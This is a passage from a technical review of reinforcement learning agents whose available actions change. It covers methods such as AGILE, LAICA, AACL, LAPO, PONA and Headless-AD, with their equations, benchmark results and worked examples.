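| CREATE | 2,111 tools | 50 | Steer a ball to a goal within 30 actions |
| Shape Stacking | 810 shapes | 20 | Build a tall, stable tower from up to 10 shapes |

CREATE, short for Chain REAction Tool Environment, is the environment that later work has used most. It has 12 tasks. In one of them, Push, a blue ball falls into the scene, and the agent has to place tools so that the blue ball knocks a red one into the goal. The agent acts once every 40 steps of the simulation, and the balls keep moving between its actions. It gets 10 points for reaching the goal, and most of the rest of its reward comes from smaller amounts for making the red ball move and for passing subgoals.

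The recommender tests only the policy, because the simulator supplies an embedding for each product and uses that embedding to calculate whether the user clicks. The calculation also includes a constant for each product, which the agent can't see. When Jain and colleagues added that constant to the embedding, every method did better, both in training and on unseen products, without any change to the policy.

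The main comparison covered six tasks: three from CREATE and one from each of the other environments. With unseen actions, the full method did better on all six than the two nearest-action policies and a version of the scoring policy that used embeddings from the simpler, non-hierarchical encoder. Each result is an average over 5,000 episodes and five training runs (eight in Grid World). The method also did well on most of the other nine CREATE tasks. It still worked without the rewards for subgoals, although results varied more between runs.

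When the agent failed in CREATE, it sometimes put a tool in slightly the wrong place, or the embedding gave the wrong direction for a conveyor belt. More recordings might correct the embedding. In Shape Stacking, the agent sometimes started with a tall but unstable shape such as a pyramid. This looks more like a planning error, since the pyramid does add height at first.

### How different the new actions can be

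In the main CREATE experiments, unseen tools belonged to the same classes as the training tools and differed in angle or a similar property. In the harder test described earlier, the agent trained with seven classes of tool and still solved a reasonable share of three tasks with six other classes, such as fans and conveyor belts. But the validation tools came from the same classes as the test tools, so Jain and colleagues had picked the version of the policy that worked best with other tools from those classes. An engineer who connects a new kind of tool can't choose a policy this way.

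In the same test in Shape Stacking, an agent trained on domes, rectangles, capsules, triangles, arches and spheres performed poorly with cubes, cones, cylinders, tetrahedrons and tilted versions of the rectangles and triangles. Jain and colleagues suggest that the agent hadn't trained on enough classes of shape. The problem seems to lie in the policy rather than the encoder, because the encoder grouped the new shapes well by class in two-dimensional plots.

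To measure the decline more finely, they generated 7,566 tools, trained a policy on 762 of them that were at least 15 degrees apart, and drew the test tools from the rest. They varied how far each test tool was from the closest training tool, first in angle and then in embedding distance. They also varied the share of available tools that was unseen. Performance fell gradually in all three cases. In these tests, the encoder had trained on all 7,566 tools, so the decline comes from the policy alone. The decline could be steeper with an encoder that has never seen the new tools either.

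The zero-shot policy can use new tools without retraining. A network trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to catch up, with either the scoring design or a standard output layer. But the zero-shot policy had trained for 60 million steps, so it saves steps overall only after about twenty changes of tools, compared with training from scratch each time. That would suit a shop whose products change every day better than a factory that replaces one machine a year. The zero-shot policy is also a good starting point for further training. When Jain and colleagues continued to train it on the new tools, it quickly reached the best performance. Methods that retrain only part of the agent when actions arrive are meant to reduce the amount of retraining needed even more.

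### Results with five to nine recordings

All of these results rely on 1,024 recordings of each action. Alchihabi and colleagues repeated three of the CREATE tasks with five, seven or nine recordings of each action, using the same split of tools. They compared AGLO with the scoring policy of Jain and colleagues, using either the hierarchical encoder or the simpler one for that policy. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of episodes in which the target ball moved at all, followed by the percentage in which it reached the goal.

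| Recordings per tool | Method | Push | Navigate | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Simple encoder | 25 / 5 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 5 | Hierarchical encoder | 15 / 3 | 17 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| 5 | AGLO | 48 / 23 | 49 / 13 | 37 / 0 |
| 7 | Simple encoder | 15 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 7 | Hierarchical encoder | 21 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 7 | AGLO | 46 / 20 | 44 / 11 | 34 / 7 |
| 9 | Simple encoder | 30 / 6 | 8 / 1 | 8 / 0 |
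| 9 | Hierarchical encoder | 25 / 5 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 9 | AGLO | 47 / 21 | 50 / 16 | 33 / 8 |

AGLO does much better than the other two methods, but its success rates are low. With five recordings per tool, it reached the goal in 23 percent of Push episodes, 13 percent of Navigate episodes and no Obstacle episodes. In about half of the Push and Navigate episodes and most of the Obstacle ones, the target ball never moved. AGLO's average reward of 2.49 per Obstacle episode makes that result look better than it is, because CREATE also rewards partial progress.

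More recordings didn't clearly help AGLO in Push, where its success rate was 23 percent with five, 20 percent with seven and 21 percent with nine. Each figure comes from three runs of 200 episodes, so chance alone could explain the differences. Something other than the number of recordings seems to limit AGLO in Push within this range. But in Obstacle, it reached the goal only with seven or more recordings.

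Most of AGLO's advantage in Push comes from the synthetic mixtures, the change to policy training mentioned earlier. Without them, AGLO scored 7 percent, not far above the 5 and 3 percent of the older methods. The full version of AGLO also did better with tools the agent already knew. During training on Push, the older methods settled on poor policies or became unstable, while AGLO kept improving on both training and test tools. The older methods' low scores therefore reflect a failure to learn the task as well as a failure to extend it to new tools, so the gap between them and AGLO doesn't measure generalisation alone.

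CREATE remains in use, though not always for this purpose. *A representational framework for learning and encoding structurally enriched trajectories* (2025) used it as the main environment to study how agents can represent past experience and reuse it in different tasks.

### Actions that depend on each other

For a robot that has to hang a picture, a nail is a good choice only if there is also a hammer in the toolbox. The scoring policy can't take this into account, because the nail's score depends only on the state and the nail. *Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce AGILE, a policy in which an action's score also depends on the other actions in the list.

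This is consistent with the result of Boutilier and colleagues that the best policy is a fixed ranking of the actions in each state, because their setting is different. There, the available actions are drawn at random and independently at every step, so the current list doesn't help predict later ones. AGILE is for tasks where the list stays the same for a whole episode, so if a hammer is available now, it will still be available after the nail is in place.

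AGILE computes its scores in four steps:

1. It joins the embedding of each available action to the state, which gives one vector per action.
2. A graph attention network updates each vector using the others. For every pair of actions it calculates a weight that says how relevant the second is to the first, and each action's new vector is a weighted mix of the whole list. It does this twice.
3. It averages the new vectors into a summary of the list.
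4. The utility function scores each action from its new vector, the state and the summary.

The agent can then apply a softmax to the scores as before, or treat them as Q-values and take the action with the highest. In the picture example, training should make the nail's weight on the hammer large, so that the nail's new vector, and therefore its score, changes when the hammer is missing.

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues tested this first in a grid with two rivers of lava, one orange and one pink. The agent always has five skills and gets two more at random from a set of four, which includes digging away orange lava and digging away pink lava. All of these skills appear in training. An agent that steps into lava dies unless it digs on the next move, so before stepping in it has to know whether it can dig. All the methods learned to reach the goal every time, but the policies that didn't take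 the list of actions as an input always walked around the rivers. AGILE took the shortcut through the lava when it had the right skill.

The version of CREATE used to test AGILE adds five activators: fire, water, electricity, a magnet and a spring. A cannon works only if it touches fire, and a trampoline only if it touches a spring. Each episode offers 23 ordinary tools and two activators. AGILE did better than the original scoring policy with both training tools and unseen ones. A standard network that hides the outputs of unavailable tools learned poorly even in training, and it has no outputs for unseen tools. Every activator appeared in training, so only ordinary tools were unseen. An agent given a new cannon has to infer from the cannon's embedding that it needs fire, but the agent has already learned in training what fire does.

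In the other tests, the agent recommends six items at a time out of 20. Users like a list best when its items share a main category but vary within it, such as shirts in different colours, so the agent should find out which category is most common among the 20. AGILE again did better than policies that score each item separately. Its advantage was smaller in a version that used data from a real recommender system, with simulated users modelled on the recorded clicks. That version is also weak evidence about unseen actions, because 30 of its 58 test items had appeared in training.

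A simpler design provides much of the benefit. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues built versions that gave the utility function the original embeddings and a summary of the list, without the new vector for each action. These did as well as AGILE in the lava grid. AGILE was only 5 to 20 percent better in the recommender tasks, but 30 to 50 percent better in CREATE. A single summary can record that the agent can dig through orange lava, or that most of the items are shirts, but it is less suited to recording which of 23 tools goes with which activator.

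The full design also takes more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, from 625 for the 25 tools in this version of CREATE to 250,000 for a list of 500 products like the one in the earlier recommender. Designers can leave out pairs they know are irrelevant. In the lava grid, dropping the connections between skills that are always available reduced the number of connections from 49 to 29, and the agent learned slightly faster.

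## Retraining only the step from decision to action

A policy that scores any list of actions can use a new action immediately if it is given the action's embedding. Without the embedding, the agent must learn about the action from data. Retraining the whole network is slow, and much of that work is unnecessary because a new action mostly changes how the agent gets somewhere. When the grid robot gets a fifth move, for example, it should still head for mostly the same places.

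Several methods split the policy in two. One part maps the state to a decision, a point in an abstract space. The other part, a translator, turns that point into one of the available actions. When new actions are added, mainly the translator has to change.

Suppose the robot's abstract space has two coordinates, one for movement east and one for movement north. The translator stores a pair of numbers for each action, such as (1, 0) for east and (0, 1) for north. An action's score is the inner product of its pair and the decision, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a cell where the goal lies to the north-east, the decision is (0.8, 0.9), and the robot goes north 44 percent of the time and east 40 percent. When an engineer adds a diagonal step, the translator only has to learn the two numbers in its pair, which turn out to be (1, 1). With the same decision, the robot then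 takes the diagonal step 50 percent of the time, north 22 percent and east 20 percent.

### What an agent loses by lacking an action

Chandak and colleagues built a method of this kind, called LAICA, for a setting they call the lifelong Markov decision process. It starts as an ordinary decision process with an empty action set. Before each episode, a batch of new actions joins the set with some probability, and no action ever leaves it. The states, the rewards and the effects of the existing actions stay the same. Every action has a hidden vector e that determines its effects, but the agent sees only a label such as "action 57" and has to infer what the action does.

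Formally, their assumption that similar actions have similar effects, known as smoothness, is

‖P(· | s, eᵢ) − P(· | s, eⱼ)‖₁ ≤ ρ ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖₁

The left side adds up the differences between the two actions' probabilities of leading to each next state. The right side is the distance between the actions' vectors, multiplied by a constant ρ. If ρ is 1 and two vectors are 0.01 apart, the probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total in every state.

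The assumption limits how much an agent can lose because some actions haven't arrived yet. Let v* be the value of the best policy that could use every possible action, and v the value of the best policy that uses only the available ones. Let ε be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. (The paper's wording defines ε by distances among the available actions, but its proof uses this definition.) If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, Theorem 1 gives

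v* − v ≤ γρεR_max / (1 − γ)²

The proof takes the ideal policy and replaces each action with the nearest available one. Each replacement changes the next-state probabilities by at most ρε. These changes affect which states the agent reaches later, so the difference in how often it visits each state can build up to γρε/(1 − γ). Multiplying this difference by R_max and by 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all discounted rewards, gives the bound. The best policy that uses the available actions must do at least as well as the modified policy.

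The bound depends heavily on the discount γ. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, it is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The largest possible return, R_max/(1 − γ), is 10 at γ = 0.9, so the agent loses at most 9 percent of it. At γ = 0.99 the largest return is 100, and the agent could lose up to 99 percent of it. Returns can go as low as −100, so the theorem still rules out the worst results, but it guarantees little. Chandak and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their maze and 0.9 in their recommender tasks.

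If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, ε and the loss both shrink towards zero. But a single possible action unlike any of the available ones makes ε large. At γ = 0.9, no two returns can differ by more than 20, so the bound is uninformative once ρε exceeds about 0.22, where it passes 20. At γ = 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.02. An arm that opens doors might let the grid robot reach a goal that no sequence of moves could reach, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how much the robot loses without the arm. Chandak and colleagues don't expect LAICA to work well once such an unrelated action arrives.

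Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. A second theorem allows for an imperfect translator by replacing ρε with ρε + δ, where δ reflects how far the translator's actions can miss the intended effect in the worst case. A δ of 0.01 would double the bound in the example, from 0.9 to 1.8.

### Learning the translator without rewards

The training signal for the translator comes from the 2019 method. The main difference is that the network that takes the states before and after an action, called the inverse-dynamics network q, now outputs a probability distribution over points in the abstract space instead of a single point. The translator T has to name the action from a point drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

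E[log T(a | e)] − λ KL(q(e | s, s′) ‖ p(e))

where p is a bell curve around zero and λ sets the strength of the penalty for straying from it. As in 2019, this needs no rewards. Each time actions arrive, LAICA does the following:

1. It keeps all its weights and adds a row of untrained weights to the translator for each new action.
2. It takes random actions from the enlarged set and records the state before and after each one.
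3. It trains the translator and the inverse-dynamics network on these records.
4. It freezes the translator and goes on training the decision part by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The agent still has to act to learn without rewards. In the maze, step 2 took 500 random episodes of up to 150 moves each, or up to 75,000 random moves after every change. The recommenders needed 2,000 random sequences of suggestions. In step 4, the decision part also keeps learning, although it needs no new weights.

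Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA in a maze with 256 combinations of eight actuators and in the two recommender tasks they had used in 2019. They randomly split each task's actions into five equal batches and released the batches one at a time. One baseline started from scratch after each change. The other kept its policy and added outputs for the new actions, as an engineer might add w₅ and b₅ to the grid robot's network. The better of two versions of LAICA did almost twice as well as both baselines on all three tasks. The baseline with added outputs kept its old skills but was slow to benefit from the new actions, and in the maze it sometimes failed altogether.

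Some of this lead is unrelated to new actions, since LAICA was ahead before the first change, just as the 2019 method did well with large fixed sets. Also, because the actions were divided at random, most new ones closely resembled old ones. In the maze, a new combination of actuators usually pushes the agent in nearly the same direction as an existing one. The experiments therefore test LAICA where the smoothness assumption helps most. They do not measure forgetting, and because no action was ever removed, the agent never had to return to an earlier set.

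### Choosing which new actions to accept

LAICA accepts every new action, so the agent spends time exploring useless ones. *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a filter. The method takes the shortest successful route the agent found with its old actions and counts how often each action occurs on it. The most frequent action gets a weight of 1, and the others get proportionally less. For every pair of actions on the route, the method multiplies each action's displacement by its weight and adds the two results to get an "ideal action". A new action at distance d from the nearest ideal action scores 1/(1 + d), and the agent accepts new actions that score above the average.

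Suppose the grid robot's best route goes north six times and east three times. The weights are 1 for north and 0.5 for east, so the ideal action moves the robot one cell north and half a cell east. A diagonal step north-east is 0.5 away from this and scores 0.67, while one south-west is 2.5 away and scores 0.29. The average is 0.48, so the robot accepts only the north-east step.

This method generally learned faster than LAICA in a maze and on a slippery frozen lake, with four changes of the action set, but their final performance was similar. Accepting the same number of new actions at random worked poorly, so the gain came from which actions the method chose as well as from having fewer of them. The comparison is a little uneven because Ye and colleagues also removed duplicate actions from the starting set and used a looser rule for when to stop training the translator. A variant that combines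 only actions from the same part of the route cut selection time in one maze test from 813 to 348 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a run of 10,000 episodes.

Each change required 10,000 recorded state–action pairs, or 50,000 in one of the maze set-ups. The filter also requires the displacement of each new action before the agent has tried it. The old actions and the old policy carry over, but Ye and colleagues do not report how much the agent forgets. A more serious weakness is that the filter favours actions like those on the old route. A long jump over a wall might shorten the journey more than any other action, but it could differ so much from the small steps around the wall that the filter would reject it before the robot tried it.

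### When actions also disappear

A robot may lose actions too, for example when an actuator breaks. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* covers both cases with a method called AACL, which has the same two-part design as LAICA. When actions arrive, AACL adds outputs to the translator, and when actions disappear, it blocks theirs. It first explores at random without rewards to train the translator and an encoder, which has the role of the inverse-dynamics network. To limit forgetting, it adds a penalty to the translator's loss:

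(λ/2) Σⱼ Σₖ Fₖʲ (δₖ − δₖʲ)²

Here δₖ is one of the translator's weights, and δₖʲ is its value after training on an earlier action set j. Fₖʲ measures how much that weight mattered to the translator's predictions at the time. The penalty for changing a weight therefore grows with its importance, so unimportant weights can change freely to fit the new actions. The encoder and the decision part also keep learning, without this penalty.

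In the main test, the agent trained on a grid task with sets of three, five and seven actions, in increasing or decreasing order, for 3 million steps per set. In the table, return is the average over all three sets at the end, and forgetting is the drop in performance on an earlier set after training on a later one. An agent with access to all the action sets throughout scored 0.94.

| Method | Return, growing set | Forgetting, growing set | Return, shrinking set | Forgetting, shrinking set |
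|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACL | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Standard network, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Standard network with a mask per set | 0.72 | −0.04 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

When the action set grew, plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as AACL, although it helped that the standard network had outputs for all seven actions from the start. An old policy still works after new actions arrive, so there is less to forget. AACL's lead was much larger when the set shrank. The penalty explains only part of that lead, since AACL without it still scored 0.73 on the shrinking set, with forgetting of 0.06.

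The results were weaker in two video games with shrinking action sets. In Bigfish, AACL scored 10.0, compared with 3.0 for the next best method and 24.8 for the agent with access to all the sets. In Atlantis, where every action is important, AACL scored about 33,000, compared with nearly 297,000 for the agent with access to all the sets. Its forgetting in Atlantis was 0.45, meaning it lost much of what it had learned despite having a stable abstract space.

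### Abstract actions from video

LAICA and AACL learn their abstract space from actions the agent has taken itself. Video offers far more behaviour to learn from, but it rarely comes with a record of the commands. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, presented LAPO, a method that learns from video in three stages:

1. One network sees two consecutive frames and outputs a short code, called a latent action. Another sees only the earlier frame and the code, and has to predict the later frame. The code is too small to hold a whole frame, so it comes to describe what changed.
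2. A policy learns to predict the code from the current frame alone, and so learns to imitate whoever is acting in the video.
3. A small translator learns to turn codes into real commands, from examples that include both.

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on 16 video games, using about 8 million frames of expert play. With the policy frozen, a translator trained on fewer than 256 labelled transitions matched an agent that had learned from scratch for 4 million steps. That agent had no expert video, so the comparison reflects the benefit of the video as well as the benefit of separating the policy from the translator. Fitting a new translator doesn't change the policy's weights, so the policy keeps everything it has learned. But the policy is trained to imitate its videos, so nothing in that training would lead it to choose an effect that never occurs in them, even if a new actuator could produce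 it.

Giving the translator more labelled data eventually stopped helping. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because the translator receives the code but not the state, and one code can stand for different commands in different states. They also trained the translator and the policy's last layers inside the game, using rewards. This version reached the expert's level within 4 million steps, while learning from scratch reached 44 percent of that level. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) allows either freezing or fine-tuning the policy in LAPO's last stage, but only freezing guarantees that the policy keeps its old behaviour.

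In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much latent actions depend on the state. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, they took codes that were possible in one state and searched for commands that would produce the same codes in other states. In 73 percent of cases, they found no commands that came close enough. They also found that 95 percent of the outcomes they sampled could be reached by at least two substantially different sequences of commands. Such sequences share a code, so the policy can't choose between them, even if one uses much more energy.

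Ki and colleagues prove that an improvement in the abstract space carries over to the real one if commands have deterministic effects, the policy uses only codes observed in the same state, and the translator is ideal and takes the state into account. For the best abstract policy to also be the best real one, rewards must depend only on the states before and after an action. LAICA's model relies on a similar assumption. Ki and colleagues used these results to build a method that keeps the policy close to observed codes. With command labels for 5 percent of the data, it had the highest success rate of the latent-action methods on all five visual manipulation tasks.

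Robot systems often retrain more than the translator. According to *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning from video, the LAPA model replaces its output layer for codes with one for real commands and is then fine-tuned, so the codes are not used when the robot runs. *ConLA* (2026) does the same and updates every weight in its language model, leaving only the vision network frozen. *EgoLAM* (2026) trains the policy and the translator together on expert commands, although it also tests a frozen policy. Updating the policy lets it adjust to the robot but removes the protection against forgetting.

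Real commands can help even earlier, while the codes are being learned. In ordinary video, much of what changes between frames has nothing to do with the person or robot acting. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) added moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes to four simulated control tasks, and LAPO did worse than simpler methods. An improved version recovered some of the loss. Using the true commands for 2.5 percent of the data while learning the codes then raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44 percent of what imitation achieves with all the commands.

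In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) jointly train the codes, the policy and a translator with 4 million weights. For each of five tasks on a real robot arm, they used 10 robot demonstrations with commands and 40 videos of people. The arm succeeded in 70 percent of trials, compared with 48 percent for a similar policy that used only the robot demonstrations. Three systems with frozen codes, learned from more than a million trajectories, succeeded in 8 to 27 percent. ELA did not help with opening an oven, which requires precise control.

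These results make it less likely that someone can swap the translator without changing anything else. Codes learned from one robot's commands work better on that robot but may suit the next set of actuators less well. The experiments don't settle this, because each fits a translator to a single set of controls and never replaces them.

### New items in recommender systems

Recommender systems get new actions all the time, because every new article or video is one. LAICA would respond to each batch of new items by showing users random suggestions, which few companies would want to do. But companies do have logs of past recommendations and how users reacted to them. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to learn about items that do not appear in them. In its setting, each recommendation has no effect on later ones.

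The usual way to learn from logs is to reweight each logged reward by π(a | x)/π₀(a | x), where x describes the user, π₀ is the policy that produced the logs and π is the policy being trained. A new item has no logged rewards to reweight, and in the experiments, policies trained this way never chose one.

Kishimoto and colleagues avoid this problem by describing items by their features. For a video's thumbnail, the features might be which character it shows and whether its title is large or small. Suppose people watch for 3 minutes on average when the thumbnail shows a woman and a small title, 5 minutes with a woman and a large title, and 4 minutes with a man and a small title. If the effects of the features add up, people should watch for 6 minutes when it shows a man and a large title. But if the large title covers the man's face, they might watch for only 2 minutes.

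An earlier estimator, PseudoInverse, assumes that effects add up in this way. Kishimoto and colleagues relax the assumption by letting a chosen group of s features interact. With fₗ(a) for the value of feature l, they assume that the expected reward has the form

q(x, a) = Σₗ qₗ(x, fₗ(a)) + q₁:ₛ(x, f₁(a), …, fₛ(a))

They call this local linearity. For every kind of user, the old policy that produced the logs must also have had some chance of showing every combination of the s interacting features and every value of each other feature. A new combination of familiar features can meet this condition, but a video in a new genre can't, because the logs contain no data for estimating the genre's effect.

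Their estimator, LCPI, calculates the direction in which to adjust the policy as

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) ∇log π(a | xᵢ) 1ₐᵀ ] Γ⁺(xᵢ) 1ₐᵢ rᵢ

Here 1ₐ is a list of zeros and ones that records an item's features and which combination of the interacting features it has, and rᵢ is the reward for the logged item aᵢ. The matrix Γ is the average of 1ₐ1ₐᵀ under the old policy, and Γ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which takes the place of the inverse when Γ has none. As in linear regression, the factors after the bracket turn one logged reward into a rough estimate of how much each feature adds to the reward. The bracket applies these estimates to every item, including the new ones, and shifts the policy towards items whose features add more. If both conditions hold, the result is correct on average.

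If local linearity fails, LCPI can be wrong even about old items that the logs cover well. The full method, PONA, therefore mixes it with a standard estimator called doubly robust, giving LCPI a weight of κ and the standard estimator a weight of 1 − κ. With a larger κ, the policy chooses new items more often but chooses worse among the old ones, which is the closest this method comes to forgetting. Kishimoto and colleagues suggest choosing κ by estimating each policy's value on held-out logs. However, if that estimate uses simple reweighting, any probability the policy gives to new items counts as zero reward, so the tuning is biased against new items. An operator can instead require a minimum share of new items, which reduces total reward somewhat.

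In simulations with 243 items, PONA earned about as much total reward as the doubly robust method alone while also choosing new items. Used alone, LCPI chose well among new items when it had at least 2,000 logged decisions, but it earned less total reward. When Kishimoto and colleagues made the rewards violate local linearity more strongly, LCPI's total reward fell. PONA was less affected because it gave more weight to the standard estimator.

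Another experiment with PONA used KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app that records how nearly all of 1,411 users responded to each of 3,327 videos, so it could check choices that a normal log would not cover. The videos were reduced to 117 actions with four features each, and reward was the share of a video that a user watched. PONA chose much better among new actions than a model that predicts reward directly from the features. That model and PseudoInverse did no better there than random choice. PONA's total reward was again only comparable to that of the doubly robust method, so its main benefit was that it showed users new videos with little or no loss in viewing.

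## Learning what unlabelled actions do by trying them

An agent can find out what a new action does by taking it, without being retrained, even if nobody has described the action or recorded its effects. If the grid robot gets a fifth move labelled only "5", it could make the move once, observe that it is now one cell further north and one further east, and plan with the move from then on.

A network with frozen weights can keep that observation only in its input or its memory. Ordinary training does little to teach it to use either in this way, because when the task never changes, the weights can hold everything the network needs. Meta-reinforcement learning teaches in-context adaptation by training the network on many different tasks, so that it does well only if it identifies what is different about each new one.

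### Training a network to experiment

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this with a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal for whether the episode has ended. It plays several episodes of one task in a row and keeps its hidden state until a new task begins, when the training program clears it.

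Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so the agent can give up some reward to experiment in the first episode if what it learns earns more later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes this as a combination of slow and fast learning. During training, the weights change slowly, after several episodes at a time, while the hidden state changes at every step. After training, only the hidden state keeps changing.

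Duan and colleagues tested the agent on bandit problems, in which each lever in a row gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. They drew new probabilities for every task, so what the agent learned about lever 3 in one task was useless in the next. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, the agent scored 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classic rule that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the agent scored 438.9 and the index 463.7. The same network matched the index when they trained it to imitate the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning rather than the network.

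They also used random decision processes with 10 states and five actions, whose effects changed from one task to the next. Over 10 short episodes the agent earned 156.2, while the best hand-designed method in the comparison earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes the best hand-designed method was slightly ahead.

RL² can therefore already learn what unlabelled actions do, but its standard output layer fixes the number of actions. It can also pick up habits from its training tasks. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two levers, the first of which gives much more reward in the training tasks. The network learns to pull that lever immediately, whatever rewards it receives. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes early agents of this kind as looking for the most similar training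 task and acting as if they were in it.

### Imitating another agent's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to train such an agent from recordings alone. They first trained ordinary agents from scratch on many separate tasks and saved everything each one did, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue these learning histories. It minimises

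−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the history up to that point and aₜ is the action the recorded agent took next.

The recorded agents improve over the course of their histories, so a transformer that has several past episodes in its input can predict the next action well only if it also predicts the improvement. On a new task, the transformer predicts an action, takes it and adds the result to its input. By repeating this, it improves from episode to episode, as the recorded agents did.

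One test was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows only its own coordinates and has 20 moves per episode, each a step in one of four directions or a pause. It has to search for the goal, remember where it was, and go straight there in later episodes. Algorithm Distillation learned to do this about as well as an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps. It needed an input long enough to hold two to four episodes to do nearly as well as possible. A transformer trained only on expert episodes mostly failed to explore, because the experts in those episodes didn't search.

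Algorithm Distillation was also less biased towards actions that had usually been rewarded in training. Laskin and colleagues trained it on bandits in which the odd-numbered levers were usually the rewarding ones, then tested it on bandits that favoured the even-numbered levers. It did better than RL² and nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from. But a lever's only effect is its reward, whereas an action in Dark Room also moves the agent, and that movement was the same in all the training histories.

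### Why shuffled actions defeat it

If the second output moves the agent right in every history, the transformer can store this fact in its weights and use its input only to find the goal. That is why Algorithm Distillation did worse when Sinii and colleagues reordered or replaced its actions. They tested it in Darkroom, a version of Dark Room with 50 training actions, each a sequence of three moves.

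Shuffling the actions during training made the results on reordered actions slightly worse, even though it should force the transformer to infer what each output does from the history. Sinii and colleagues did not test why.

A likely reason is that every output has its own weights, so the network has to learn a rule such as "repeat the action that just reached the goal" separately for each of 50 outputs. There are also about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to order 50 actions, so training covers almost none of them. Still, the RL² results show that a fixed output layer can cope with actions whose meaning changes, at least when there are five of them and the agent can practise on as many random tasks as it needs. Sinii and colleagues kept the data and the architecture the same when they added shuffling, so more histories or a larger network might have given a better result.

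### The four parts of Headless-AD

Their own model, Headless-AD, is a version of Algorithm Distillation that treats all actions alike. It differs from the original in four ways.

The model is named for its lack of an output layer, or "head". Its transformer outputs a vector â, and the score of action i is the inner product â · eᵢ, where eᵢ is a vector that represents the action. Because eᵢ replaces the learned weights wᵢ of a standard network, the model's size doesn't depend on the number of actions.

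At every training step, the program draws a new set of random vectors eᵢ and puts them into the histories in place of the actions. Each vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to all the others. An action keeps its vector throughout a history, so the transformer can detect when an action is repeated. After training, the program draws one set of vectors at the start of each new task and keeps it throughout.

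The input begins with a list of the vectors of all available actions. Without this list, the transformer couldn't specify an action it hasn't tried yet, because the vectors are random and it can't predict them.

The last change is the training objective, a contrastive loss:

L = −E[ log ( exp(â · e⁺/τ) / Σᵢ exp(â · eᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here e⁺ is the vector of the next action in the recorded history, the sum runs over all available actions, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in score count. The loss falls when â points towards the right action and away from the others. It is the usual loss for choosing one option from a list, except that each option has a random vector instead of the learned weights of a standard network.

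The agent either takes the action with the highest score or turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and samples from them. To give the agent a fifth action, an engineer only has to draw a fifth vector and add it to the list.

### Three unlabelled buttons

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. It starts every episode in cell 2, and the goal is in cell 4. It has three buttons. Button A moves it one cell west, B does nothing and C moves it one cell east, but the robot observes only its cell number and its reward. The random vectors are (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The outputs below are made up, but a well-trained network should behave roughly like this.

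1. At first the input contains only the three vectors and the number 2. Nothing distinguishes the buttons, so the network outputs (1, 1, 1), which gives each a probability of 33 percent. The robot presses A.
2. The input now also shows that (1, 0, 0) took the robot from cell 2 to cell 1 without a reward. The network outputs (0, 1, 1), which gives A 16 percent and the other two 42 percent each. The robot presses B.
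3. The robot is still in cell 1, so B seems to do nothing. The network outputs (0, 0, 3), which gives C 91 percent. The robot presses C and moves back to cell 2.
4. The input now shows what all three buttons do. It also shows that there was no reward in cells 1 and 2, so the goal must be further east. The robot presses C twice more and gets its reward in cell 4.
5. The next episode starts in cell 2, with all the earlier steps still in the input. The network outputs (0, 0, 5), which gives C 99 percent, and the robot reaches the goal in two presses.

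In another run, C's vector might be (1, 0, 0). The network would then output (5, 0, 0), and the robot would behave the same way. The vectors have no meaning of their own, because during training any given vector stood for a move west about as often as a move east. The network can learn to find the vector in its input that came just before the desired change and output that vector again. Sinii and colleagues describe this as an abstract kind of copying, which transformers are known to be good at.

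The order of the list could still reveal what each action does. If "west" always came first during training, the network could learn that the first vector means west, whatever the vector is. The paper's sample code does list the actions in a fixed order, but the trained model does not seem to rely on that order, because reordering the actions did not lower its success rate.

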